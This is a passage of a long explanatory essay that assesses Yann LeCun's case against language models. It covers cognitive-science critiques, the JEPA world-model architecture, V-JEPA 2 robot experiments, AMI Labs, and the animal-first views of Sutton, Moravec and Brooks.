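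Colour is the clearer case because nobody can perceive it by touch. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that people blind from birth have consistent associations with colours, which they learn through language. They agree with sighted people more about the colours of things like bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured objects whose colour has no function. That pattern makes sense if they learned from conversation, since people have more reason to mention that a stop sign is red than that a particular mug is blue.

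So language can teach a good deal about a sense that the learner lacks, and human intelligence does not require 10^14 bytes of vision. These points support the case for text-only models less than they might seem to, because a blind person who hears that bananas are yellow has also held, peeled and eaten them. The evidence is compatible with LeCun's view that intelligence needs some contact with reality, even if that contact need not be visual.

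### Models that also see

Frontier models now train on images, audio and video as well as text, so an argument about text alone no longer applies to them. In 2024 LeCun dismissed the visual add-ons to language models as "basically hacks". He complained that models with these add-ons were not trained on video, and that they did not understand everyday physics, "at least not at the moment".

By the time of the LeCun and Manyika interview, LeCun was objecting to the method. Developers had tried cutting video into token-like pieces and training a huge model to predict the next few frames, but he said this doesn't work very well because most visual detail is unpredictable. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (July 2026) quoted him as saying that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for "real signals" such as video and industrial sensors.

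The calculation doesn't support this later claim. A developer who thinks text is too poor a source can add video, and by LeCun's own estimate a four-year-old has taken in only about 100 terabytes of visual data. The part of the original argument that still holds is that some knowledge has to come from outside text, which most developers now accept in practice. Whether a model that predicts tokens can extract that knowledge from video is a separate question about design.

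### The case from cognitive science

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, also thinks language is not enough, but for a different reason. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he distinguishes two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is implicit knowledge of the rules of a language, which lets people produce and interpret sentences. Functional linguistic competence means combining language with other abilities, such as logical and causal reasoning, modelling the world, and understanding other people. Tenenbaum's colleagues found that even GPT-2, a small model by current standards, could predict activity in the brain's language areas and how long people pause over a surprising sentence. But such models did far worse at tasks that require functional competence. The human brain handles language and much other thinking in separate systems, so fluency alone is poor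 evidence of intelligence.

Tenenbaum argues that larger models are still strikingly uneven. OpenAI's o1 scored as high as the top 0.1 per cent of American high-school students on the AIME, a very hard mathematics contest, but could not play noughts and crosses successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 got every AIME question right but less than 75 per cent of the questions in a contest for third- and fourth-graders. A system with no functional competence probably could not get a perfect score on the AIME, which takes long chains of reasoning, so the competence seems patchy rather than missing. These results are also a year old. Although human brains use separate systems for language and reasoning, one large network could develop both.

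One explanation for the patchiness is that models lack what developmental psychologists call core knowledge. This is a basic grasp of objects, actions, number, space and social relations, which children have too early to have learned it through language. Later skills build on it. Arithmetic, for example, builds on the understanding that rearranging things doesn't change how many there are. A young child who doesn't yet understand this may think that a row of coins contains more coins when someone spreads them out. Luo, Li and Deng (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* that language models acquire advanced skills without such foundations. That would explain why they fail at easy tasks and why small changes to a hard task can make them fail.

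Li and colleagues adapted classic experiments from child psychology to test models that process images as well as text. The tests covered twelve abilities, from knowing that hidden objects still exist to using tools. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, came close to human performance at understanding intentions, which children generally can't do before six or seven. But it did very badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which some children can do at three. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones. Adding images to text was therefore not enough to give models this ability, at least in that generation.

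Luo and colleagues find nothing in the architecture of language models that rules out core knowledge, and they propose generating large amounts of artificial training data to teach it. If that worked, it would support the claim that systems built on language models can reach human level. They also acknowledge that their explanation assumes machine skills depend on one another in roughly the way human skills do. Human-level reasoning might be possible by a different route.

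Tenenbaum's position is also a problem for LeCun's argument. LeCun told Fridman that babies learn a gigantic amount in their first months, mostly by observation, before they can do much to influence the world. Tenenbaum thinks brains have the capacity to model the world from the start, and that this is how they learn so much from so little. He denies that this capacity simply emerges from learning to predict patterns in sensory data, including sequences of images. If he is right, replacing text with video would not be enough by itself. Tenenbaum still calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars".

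### The long tail of questions

LeCun's other argument about data is about the training after pretraining, in which a model learns from good answers written by experts. He told Fridman that because people tend to ask similar things, this training might cover 80 per cent "or whatever" of their questions. The rest are rare questions, but there are a great many of them. A service that receives a billion questions a day would still get 200 million that the training did not cover, and a million even if coverage reached 99.9 per cent. LeCun said that the system then becomes something like a giant lookup table, which produces nonsense when a question is missing from it. He repeated the point to Manyika and added that covering more and more questions becomes ridiculously expensive.

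In 2024 LeCun could point to models that failed when someone added a random string of characters to a question, or replaced a few words with their equivalents in another language. Fridman asked what fraction of the questions people actually ask would cause such failures. LeCun didn't give a number, though his argument depends on it. There is certainly a long tail of unusual questions, but it is a serious problem only if models usually fail on questions unlike those they trained on.

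The best recent systems often succeed on unfamiliar problems. GPT-6 Astra earned a near-perfect score on unfamiliar games, which a lookup table could not have done. Systems have also solved mathematical problems that no human had solved, so nobody could have supplied the answers. LeCun's description fits training on experts' answers much better than it fits reinforcement learning, which rewards methods that a model can reuse on other questions. Gamble reports that LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to handle problems outside one's training. By that definition, current systems have at least some intelligence.

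Part of LeCun's argument still holds. Developers can automatically check proofs and programs, but not answers to most of what people ask, so models may generalise less well to those questions. Tenenbaum's group tested one such case. They told people the results of imaginary races between teams and asked them to judge how strong each competitor was. Other participants then invented complications, such as a competitor catching a stomach virus between rounds. The researchers built a prototype in which a language model writes a small probabilistic program for each situation, including any causes that the new information makes relevant, and the program calculates the answer. The prototype's judgments were much closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words alone.

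Both systems contained a language model, so the result is little evidence against using one. The prototype did better because it used a program for the calculation. Many current systems also write and run code, and a system in which the language model itself determines when to build such a program is still built on a language model.

### How LeCun's position has changed

LeCun held the core of his view before ChatGPT existed. In 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he said that people give language far too much importance and that machines had less common sense than a house cat. He already wanted systems that learn to predict the world and use those predictions to plan. He understood how language models learn, since he had promoted self-supervised learning for years. But he had worked mainly on video because he believed a system that could handle video could handle everything,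 and he told Manyika he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

In March 2024 LeCun listed four essential features of intelligence: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He said language models could do none of these, or only in a very primitive way. One of his reasons was that a model uses the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question. He expected systems that could plan their answers to appear within a few years, but with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models.

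That forecast has held up poorly. The reasoning models that appeared six months later were still autoregressive, and they used more computation on hard problems by writing more tokens. LeCun now grants that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, and in Seoul he said this is because these involve predictable sequences. That explanation seems incomplete, because a proof nobody has found is not predictable in any ordinary sense. The automatic checking of programs and proofs, which he mentioned to Manyika, explains more of the models' success.

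LeCun had also told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that the reality could be simulated. A model that writes code, runs it and sees the error messages gets feedback from its environment, even though that environment isn't physical. This may be part of why programming turned out to suit language models so well, and it fits LeCun's general principle about grounding better than it fits his emphasis on physical experience.

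LeCun's advice became blunter as he conceded more. In a Paris talk that Language Log partly transcribed, he told researchers "Don't Work on LLMs". Smith (2025) reported in December 2025, less than a month after LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta, that LeCun was in talks to raise money for AMI, which had not yet launched, at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) wrote up, he said that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". LeCun now has a large financial interest in the outcome of this dispute, as do the companies he criticises.

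His remaining case is mostly about the physical world. In Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家, he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere without human help. LeCun's point is that the teenager has watched the world for some 17 years before the first lesson. A rival could refute this claim by building a language-model system that learns to drive as quickly.

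## The alternative: models that predict in an abstract space

LeCun wants to keep the part of language modelling that worked, learning by prediction from unlabelled data, but change what the network predicts. His networks predict a summary of the next video frame rather than its pixels, and learn to make that summary during training. Most of his case against pixel prediction comes from his own years of work on video.

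### Why not predict every pixel

A language model outputs one probability for each token in its vocabulary, and a computer can easily handle 50,000 probabilities. A small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so there are about 10^473,000 possible images, too many for any network to list a probability for each. LeCun concludes in LeCun and Manyika that a model of future frames "can't represent a useful distribution".

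The simplest way around this is to output a single frame and penalise its squared difference from the real one. Suppose a ball on a ridge rolls left half the time and right half the time. The frame with the lowest average error is a blurry average of the two futures, with a faint ball on each side, even though the real ball only ever rolls to one side. LeCun and two colleagues published work on this problem in 2016, and *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for his Brown University lecture, still lists blur as a reason to avoid predicting pixels.

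Blur is a weaker objection than it was, because newer video generators don't average the possible outcomes. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time. It can start from pure noise and produce one sharp, plausible frame, and a second run might show the ball going the other way. The number of possible frames isn't a decisive objection either. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^1000 passages of a thousand tokens, and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. A video model can likewise predict a frame one small patch at a time.

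The remaining argument is that predicting pixels is wasteful. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper that LeCun co-wrote, points out that a model that predicts pixels has to place every blade of grass and every leaf. If a ball covers 400 pixels and windblown leaves cover half of a small frame, there are about 80 times as many colour values for leaves as for the ball. Most of the training signal therefore concerns details the network cannot predict. Text has this problem too, since the murderer's name is one token in a whole detective novel, but language models learned to reason anyway. So the waste makes learning from video inefficient, and only experiments can show whether the inefficiency makes it impractical.

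LeCun's alternative is for models to discard detail, as scientists do. His example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. For one mole at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, it gives a pressure of about 100,000 pascals, roughly atmospheric pressure. A full description would need the position and velocity of each of some 6 × 10^23 molecules, which the law leaves out. Physicists had to discover that pressure and temperature were the right quantities to keep, and LeCun wants a network to discover the equivalent quantities for video.

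### How JEPA works

His design for this is JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. Let x be the current video frame, a an action, and y the frame that follows. Training then goes as follows:

1. An encoder network E turns x into a list of numbers, E(x), called an embedding.
2. The encoder also turns y into an embedding, E(y).
3. A predictor network P takes E(x) and a, and outputs a guess at E(y).
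4. Training adjusts the networks to shrink the difference between the guess and E(y).

The system never has to produce an image, so the encoder can leave out details such as the leaves. Ordinary video has no record of actions, so developers hide parts of a clip and give the predictor the positions of the missing parts instead of an action.

A JEPA can reach zero prediction error without learning anything, because it produces its own targets, whereas a language model has to match a token that somebody else wrote. If E outputs all zeros for every frame and P always outputs zeros too, every prediction matches its target. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls this complete collapse, and also describes a partial version in which the embeddings vary along only a few of the available dimensions. A model that has to reconstruct the image cannot collapse like this, because its embedding must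 contain enough information to redraw the scene.

JEPA therefore needs a second term in its loss:

L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖² + λR

The first term is the squared prediction error. R is a regulariser that penalises embeddings carrying too little information, and λ sets its weight. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) gives a simpler version without actions, in which the network pulls the embeddings of several views of one image towards their average.

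One regulariser, VICReg, penalises any number in the embedding that hardly varies across the data, and any two numbers that duplicate each other. All zeros would score very badly. In the strictest version, every number has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, worked out what a simple JEPA with no separate predictor learns under that rule. Its lowest possible loss is

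L = 2[(1 − μ₁) + (1 − μ₂) + … + (1 − μₖ)]

where k is the length of the embedding and each μ is the correlation between one of its numbers for x and the same number for y. If the ball's position has a correlation of 0.95 from one frame to the next, keeping it costs 0.1. The flutter of a leaf, with a correlation of zero, costs 2. A constant would cost nothing, but the rule forbids constants. Training therefore fills the limited space with whatever is most predictable.

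But predictable things are not always important. Two crops of one photograph share its lighting and camera angle, and the same paper shows that a JEPA trained on crops can use up part of its embedding on these features. A pedestrian's decision to step off the kerb is hard to predict but matters a great deal. LeCun's diagrams include an extra variable to represent alternative outcomes, but the V-JEPA 2 predictor outputs one embedding for each action. If two quite different futures are possible, that embedding may land somewhere between them, which is a more abstract form of the blur problem.

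SIGReg, the regulariser in LeJEPA, imposes a stronger condition than VICReg. It pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun prove, under certain assumptions, that this is the best shape for an embedding when nobody knows which tasks it will be used for. Checking the shape of a cloud in a thousand dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the points onto many random lines and tests whether they form a bell curve along each one. If an encoder collapses, all its points land in the same place and fail the test. Balestriero and LeCun compare earlier defences against collapse to "a game of Whac-A-Mole". SIGReg needs about 50 lines of code and has one weight to tune.

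Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, show that SIGReg does not produce the Gaussian cloud in practice. They also argue that it shouldn't, because the prediction term ties an embedding's length to its direction, while in a Gaussian cloud the two are independent. Their looser penalty matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image collection in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. This disagreement is among JEPA researchers and may well lead to a better design, but it shows that the theory is still unsettled.

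### Planning as a search

A JEPA that takes actions into account is a world model in LeCun's sense, and a robot can use it to plan. Assran and colleagues give the robot a picture of the goal. Let z be the embedding of what the camera sees now, s the arm's current pose, and z_g the embedding of the goal picture. The planner looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

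Here P is the predicted embedding after all T actions, and the bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The planner searches for the action sequence whose predicted end state is nearest the goal.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the embedding is just the gripper's position in centimetres. The gripper is at (0, 0), the goal is 10 cm to the right at (10, 0), and a box stands between them. Each move is 10 cm, and the model has learned that the box stops the gripper after 4 cm.

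| Planned moves | Predicted end | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | (4, 0) | 6 |
| Forward, right, right | (20, 10) | 20 |
| Forward, right, back | (10, 0) | 0 |

The planner picks the last sequence. The robot makes only the first move, takes a new picture and searches again, so small errors in the prediction do not build up. A planner that looked just one move ahead would keep pushing right against the box, because moving right leaves the gripper 6 cm from the goal and moving forward leaves it 20 cm away.

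The number of action sequences grows quickly as a robot plans further ahead. With four possible moves at each step, there are 64 sequences of three moves and about 69 billion of 18. Real robot arms can also move by any amount in any direction. Assran and colleagues therefore sample candidate actions at random, keep the best, sample again near those, and repeat.

This method is attractive because a new task needs only a new goal. Oh (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that in reinforcement learning without a world model, a new task means a new reward and more training. LeCun would also add guardrail costs, which penalize any plan whose predicted states break a safety rule, and he wants planning at several levels. In his example, a person in a New York office who wants to be in Paris first plans to get to the airport, then to take a taxi there, then to walk down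 to the street to find one.

### What V-JEPA 2 did

V-JEPA 2 is the best-documented test of these ideas on a real robot. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, with parts of each clip hidden. To prevent collapse, they used an older method than SIGReg, in which a slowly changing copy of the encoder supplies the targets. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements. This training used no information about the arm's task or whether it succeeded.

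The team tested the resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training video. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour, and Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator. Octo's developers had trained it on more than a million recordings, and Assran's team trained it further on the same collection of robot video. The team adapted Cosmos to predict the results of actions and tested it in only one laboratory. Each system had ten attempts at each task in each laboratory where it was tested.

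| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | 60% | not tested |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | 70% | not tested |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
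| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

The model picked up and placed a cup in 16 of 20 attempts, while Octo managed three, a large difference even for such a small sample. When moving a box, the model succeeded 15 times and Octo 14, a difference too small to be meaningful. The result supports LeCun's view that a machine can learn most of what it needs by watching and then learn the effects of its actions from a little robot data.

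The comparison with Cosmos is harder to interpret. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action and Cosmos took four minutes, even though the planner tried ten times as many candidates with V-JEPA 2-AC. At 18 actions, picking up and placing an object takes about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and over an hour with Cosmos. This is good evidence that predicting embeddings takes less computation. But Cosmos's poor scores may partly reflect its smaller search and limited tuning, since the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

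People also did much of the planning. For picking and placing, the team supplied three pictures showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The robot worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. Within each stage the planner looked only one action ahead, so it would have got stuck behind the box in the example above. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In one test, the movement the model rated best was in roughly the right direction but about half the correct length. Frequent replanning can fix this kind of error.

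V-JEPA 2 did well at some tasks that don't involve a robot. In one, it watched a video of someone cooking and had to name the action that would begin one second later. It scored 39.7 per cent on a measure that counts a prediction as correct if the right action is among five guesses. The previous best system, which used a large language model, scored 27.6 per cent. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead. The team also connected its encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos. The combination outperformed other models of its size on several tests, which suggests that a JEPA can process video for a language-model system as well as replace one.

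### JEPA in 2026

Work on action-conditioned models has continued. LeCun's lecture presents LeWorldModel, which learns the effects of actions and uses SIGReg instead of older methods to prevent collapse. In November, NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) described a world model by Ying Wang, LeCun and others that adjusts while it plans, for instance when an object weighs less than expected. This is a step towards the continual learning that Sutskever and Hassabis think language models lack.

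The more surprising results concern text. Balestriero and LeCun's October paper is about the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models trained on different kinds of data converge on the same representation of the world. They trained a small JEPA on text alone, using pairs of descriptions of the same scene so that the encoder would keep the scene and ignore the wording. To measure whether the JEPA and an image model agreed on which items are similar, they found each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models and counted how many appeared on both lists. The JEPA, with 109 million parameters, shared about 1.8 of the ten with the image model, compared with about 1.5 for a language model with 72 billion parameters.

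Both numbers are low, but on the same collection of text, the JEPA needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction to reach the same agreement. This supports LeCun's claim that predicting every word is a wasteful way to learn what a text describes. The JEPA only produces embeddings, so it can't replace the language model, which can write, prove theorems and run programs. The paper's theory also doesn't cover models that predict the effects of actions, which LeCun wants for planning.

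A month later, *Platonic Reasoning* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) used a text JEPA to answer questions about physical simulations. An existing encoder summarises a simulation, the JEPA finds written descriptions that match the summary, and a language model uses these to answer. With only ten matched examples of simulations and text, the system scored 66.2, against 51.3 for language models that process images and had trained on the same ten examples. When the researchers replaced the matching descriptions with random ones, the score fell to 36.4, so the system was using the simulation. Existing models still scored higher on photographs and sounds, which they can already process.

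The researchers used a language model both to write the JEPA's training pairs and to produce the answers, and most of the encoders for the simulations and other data were not JEPAs. Under the test proposed earlier, which is whether a token-generating network chooses the actions, this would be a language-model system with a JEPA inside it. LeCun's own newest work therefore fits the systems claim fairly well.

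### AMI Labs

Both text papers list LeCun's company, AMI Labs, as an affiliation. The company's *Official launch* (2026) reported $1.03 billion in seed funding, and Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) confirmed its valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The investors include Jeff Bezos's investment office and Nvidia, which has therefore backed JEPA while building Cosmos. AMI wants to build systems that understand the world, remember, reason, plan and stay under control. It expects them to be used in industry, robotics and healthcare, where much of the data comes from sensors.

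AMI has not released a product. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeCun told the BBC in July that he hoped for industrial applications in 2027. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gives March 2028 as its median date for a first public release. It gives a 21 per cent chance that an AMI world model will beat leading language models on a recognised test before 2028. The forecaster acknowledges believing in language models, so a supporter of LeCun might reasonably put the chance higher. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models complementary to language models, a much milder position than LeCun's advice to abandon them.

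### The rivals that do draw the picture

LeCun says in his slides that world models should not be video generators or world simulators, but much of the field is building these. In *From Words to Worlds*, Shimel (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Runway, World Labs and several self-driving companies among the developers of world models. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through in real time. The scene stays fairly consistent for a few minutes, so a wall usually looks the same when the user looks away and back. The model generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's actions, not from geometry that someone programmed.

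This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement that generative prediction "does not work" for video. It plainly works well enough to produce long, sharp and responsive scenes, which nobody would have expected from his argument about intractable probabilities. He could reply that a convincing video can still get the physics wrong, and that a robot deciding where to put a cup doesn't need to predict the pattern on the wallpaper. Those are better objections, and the four minutes Cosmos took for each action support the second.

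The camps also differ less in their methods than in their slogans. Cosmos predicts in a compressed code rather than in raw pixels, and turns the result back into frames at the end. Oh describes the general form of a world model as an encoder, a memory of what has happened so far, a model of how the compressed state changes, and a decoder that reconstructs the observation. JEPA leaves out the decoder. The disagreement is therefore about whether the compressed state must contain enough detail to redraw the scene. Keeping that detail takes more computation, but it prevents collapse without a special penalty and lets people see what the model predicts.

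Generated pictures can also be used to train robots. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* explains that collecting robot data in the real world is expensive or impossible, while generated worlds could supply it cheaply. A robot that sees through a camera can practise in a generated kitchen, but it can't practise in a list of abstract numbers unless it uses the same encoder. Practising also avoids slow planning, because the robot learns its responses in advance. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, presents Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 as the main alternative to JEPA. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft by training on recordings of people playing and then practising inside its own model, without touching the real game.

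### What JEPA systems have not shown

No published JEPA result comes close to the abilities of the house cat that LeCun often mentions. V-JEPA 2-AC moved a cup across a table when people showed it pictures of the intermediate steps. It did not work out those steps, choose its own goals, or explore an unfamiliar room. Its developers name long-range planning as a limitation, partly because each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate. Planning at several levels, as in a trip from an office to Paris, is still only a diagram in LeCun's lecture, and AMI's two autumn papers are about matching text to other data.

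No JEPA system has beaten leading language models at general reasoning, programming or mathematics, and FutureSearch found no current world model, generative or otherwise, that had directly beaten them. This may not trouble LeCun, who expects physical competence to come first. But the argument that JEPA could lead to human-level AI then depends on systems that predict physical events, such as what happens to a cup, also learning to think about everything else. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by 蒋, says it is still unclear what a world model should represent, or whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

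## The case that animal-level intelligence must come first

LeCun sees human intelligence as a late addition to what animals already have, so he expects a machine that can predict what happens to a cup to go on to think about everything else. On a slide for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) wrote that human-level AI would take "Years to decades" and that cat-level and dog-level AI would arrive before it. He repeated both statements six months later in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington (LeCun, 2024).

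As worded, this is a prediction about order. Global Advisors' *Quote* (2025) gives a stronger version, in which "we will have to reach" the two animal levels first. But that source is a consultancy's page of quotations, so the slides are better evidence of what LeCun claims.

### The hardest step

In the December 2025 episode of The Information Bottleneck, LeCun said the hardest step is reaching dog-level intelligence. A machine at that level would have most of the ingredients, he said, because it could model the world and plan with that model. In his view, the remaining differences between people and other primates are a bigger brain and perhaps language. He doesn't think language can be very complicated, since two small and recently evolved brain areas handle it: Wernicke's area, which helps people understand speech, and Broca's area, which helps them produce it. In his 2024 slides, he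 had already granted that language models "(at best) approximate" the functions of these areas, and asked where the equivalent of the prefrontal cortex was, the region behind the forehead that does much of the planning. On this view, developers have built a version of the last piece of human-level AI but still lack the pieces that should have come first.

LeCun probably underestimates how much remains after dog-level intelligence. If the brain handles language and most reasoning in separate systems, as Tenenbaum argues, then adding language areas to a dog's brain would not produce a mathematician. Most of the difference would have to come from the bigger human brain, so LeCun would be relying on scale for the step from animal to human. That would be consistent with his position, because he objects to scaling the wrong design, not to scaling itself. In ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, a 2022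 interview, he said that scaling is necessary but not sufficient, and that any network with some common sense will be big.

In the December 2025 interview, LeCun said that if research on world models and planning goes well for the next two years, machines might come close to human level, or perhaps only dog level, within five to ten years. He thought it more likely that researchers would run into an unforeseen obstacle, in which case it could take twenty years or more. He seems to expect only a short gap between dog level and human level, since he puts both in the same five-year window.

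LeCun has also used the claim to argue about priorities. When a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024 stressed the need to learn how to control ultra-intelligent AI, LeCun replied that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat, as Simple Model's *AI Boom's Best-Credentialed Skeptic* reports. His argument holds only if cat-level AI has to come first. Otherwise a system could become dangerous while still being worse than a cat at physical tasks such as jumping.

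LeCun also compares the size of language models with that of a cat's brain. According to Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he estimated that a cat has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections (synapses) each, or 1.6 trillion synapses in all. GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. If a synapse is equivalent to a parameter, GPT-4 was already the size of a cat's brain, so LeCun concluded that machines must be missing something conceptual. *LLM vs. a cat?* objects that a synapse, with the cells it connects, is much more complicated than a parameter. A commenter there argued in the opposite direction that much of a cat's brain keeps its heart beating and coordinates its legs, which a language model doesn't need to do. The comparison also assumes that the cat is smarter, but GPT-4 can do things a cat cannot, such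 as summarise the news, so the two may simply have learned different things.

### Sutton's squirrel

Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", reaches a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he said, "If we understood a squirrel, I think we'd be almost all the way there", meaning almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He argued that people were animals before they had language, and that language is "just a small veneer on the surface".

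Sutton starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A squirrel has goals, such as getting nuts. It acts, sees what happens and changes its behaviour. Sutton says that predicting the next token is not a goal in this sense, because the prediction doesn't affect which tokens arrive. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it does something. The animal can also check what it has learned by comparing its prediction with what happens.

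He describes an agent with four parts. A policy chooses actions, a value function estimates how well things are going, a perception component works out the current situation, and a model of the world predicts what each action will lead to. The value function solves the problem of rewards that arrive late, through a method Sutton helped to invent called temporal difference learning. After each step, the learner calculates

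δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value estimated before the step, V(s′) is the value estimated after it, r is any reward received during the step, and γ is a discount on later rewards. In chess, V can be the estimated chance of winning. Suppose it rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when the learner captures a piece. With no reward until the game ends and no discount, δ is 0.2, and the learner becomes more likely to make that kind of move. If a blunder then lowers the estimate from 0.7 to 0.4, δ is −0.3, and the learner becomes less likely to repeat the blunder. The learner can learn from both moves long before the game ends. Sutton thinks people who spend ten years building a company learn in much the same way, by noticing when success has become more likely.

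Patel objected that developers already give language models goals, such as by rewarding them for solving mathematical problems. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he said mathematics is closer to standard planning, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from that world. This concession matters for the animal-first claim because it allows a machine to become very good at mathematics without anything like a squirrel's experience. Sutton's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that a language model in use does not adjust its parameters when something surprises it, whereas a squirrel's brain changes all the time. He thinks the world is too big for developers to teach everything in advance, since no training set includes the habits of one particular client or office.

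Sutton is too sweeping when he says that nature contains no supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the right answer, and that imitation is not a basic way in which animals learn. Young zebra finches learn their song by copying an adult. Sutton could answer that the finch still has to practise by trial and error until its song matches the one it remembers, but the remembered song came from another bird.

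People depend on imitation much more than other animals do. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps improve a step or two. Sutton agreed with this account but called imitation a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning. Imitation may be a minor part of how a brain works, but it accounts for most of what people can do and squirrels cannot, including, as Patel pointed out, going to the moon.

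LeCun agrees with Sutton about animals but gives reinforcement learning a far smaller role. He told ZDNET that making it efficient would turn it into a "cherry on the cake", because people learn how the world works mostly by observing. In his slides, he recommends abandoning it in favour of planning with a world model, except when a plan does not turn out as predicted. He would then use it to correct either the world model or the critic, a component that estimates future costs.

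LeCun's and Sutton's designs are closer than this suggests. LeCun's critic does much the same job as Sutton's value function, and his design has built-in costs that work like rewards, such as whatever makes nine-month-old babies want to stand up. Sutton says that an agent learns its model of the world from everything it senses, and that reward is only "a small, crucial part" of that model. They disagree mainly about where the data should come from. LeCun is willing to train on a million hours of video that other people filmed, while Sutton wants the learner to generate its own data by acting.

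### Moravec, Brooks and the order of evolution

Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist after whom Moravec's paradox is named, made a version of this argument in the 1980s. He put rough numbers on the paradox in *The Universal Robot*, an essay from the early 1990s. He estimated that the average computer of the day was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

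Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the parts of the brain involved until both feel effortless. Abstract thought feels difficult because it is so recent that people are still bad at it. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", an image Sutton used 37 years later. Moravec believed that human reasoning works only because the older knowledge of how to see and move supports it.

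Moravec later used another image, which suggests that animal-level intelligence need not always come first. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares calculation in people to little ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which appear only when the turbulence dies down. People calm it imperfectly, by concentrating hard. He wrote that removing the deep water is much easier, because "ripples are safer in a shallow pan". An abacus handles numbers better than human memory does, so at least some kinds of reasoning do not need the animal intelligence that supports them in people.

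The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks based a research programme on this evolutionary argument. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he noted that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. From this timing, he inferred that language and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and survive in a changing world.

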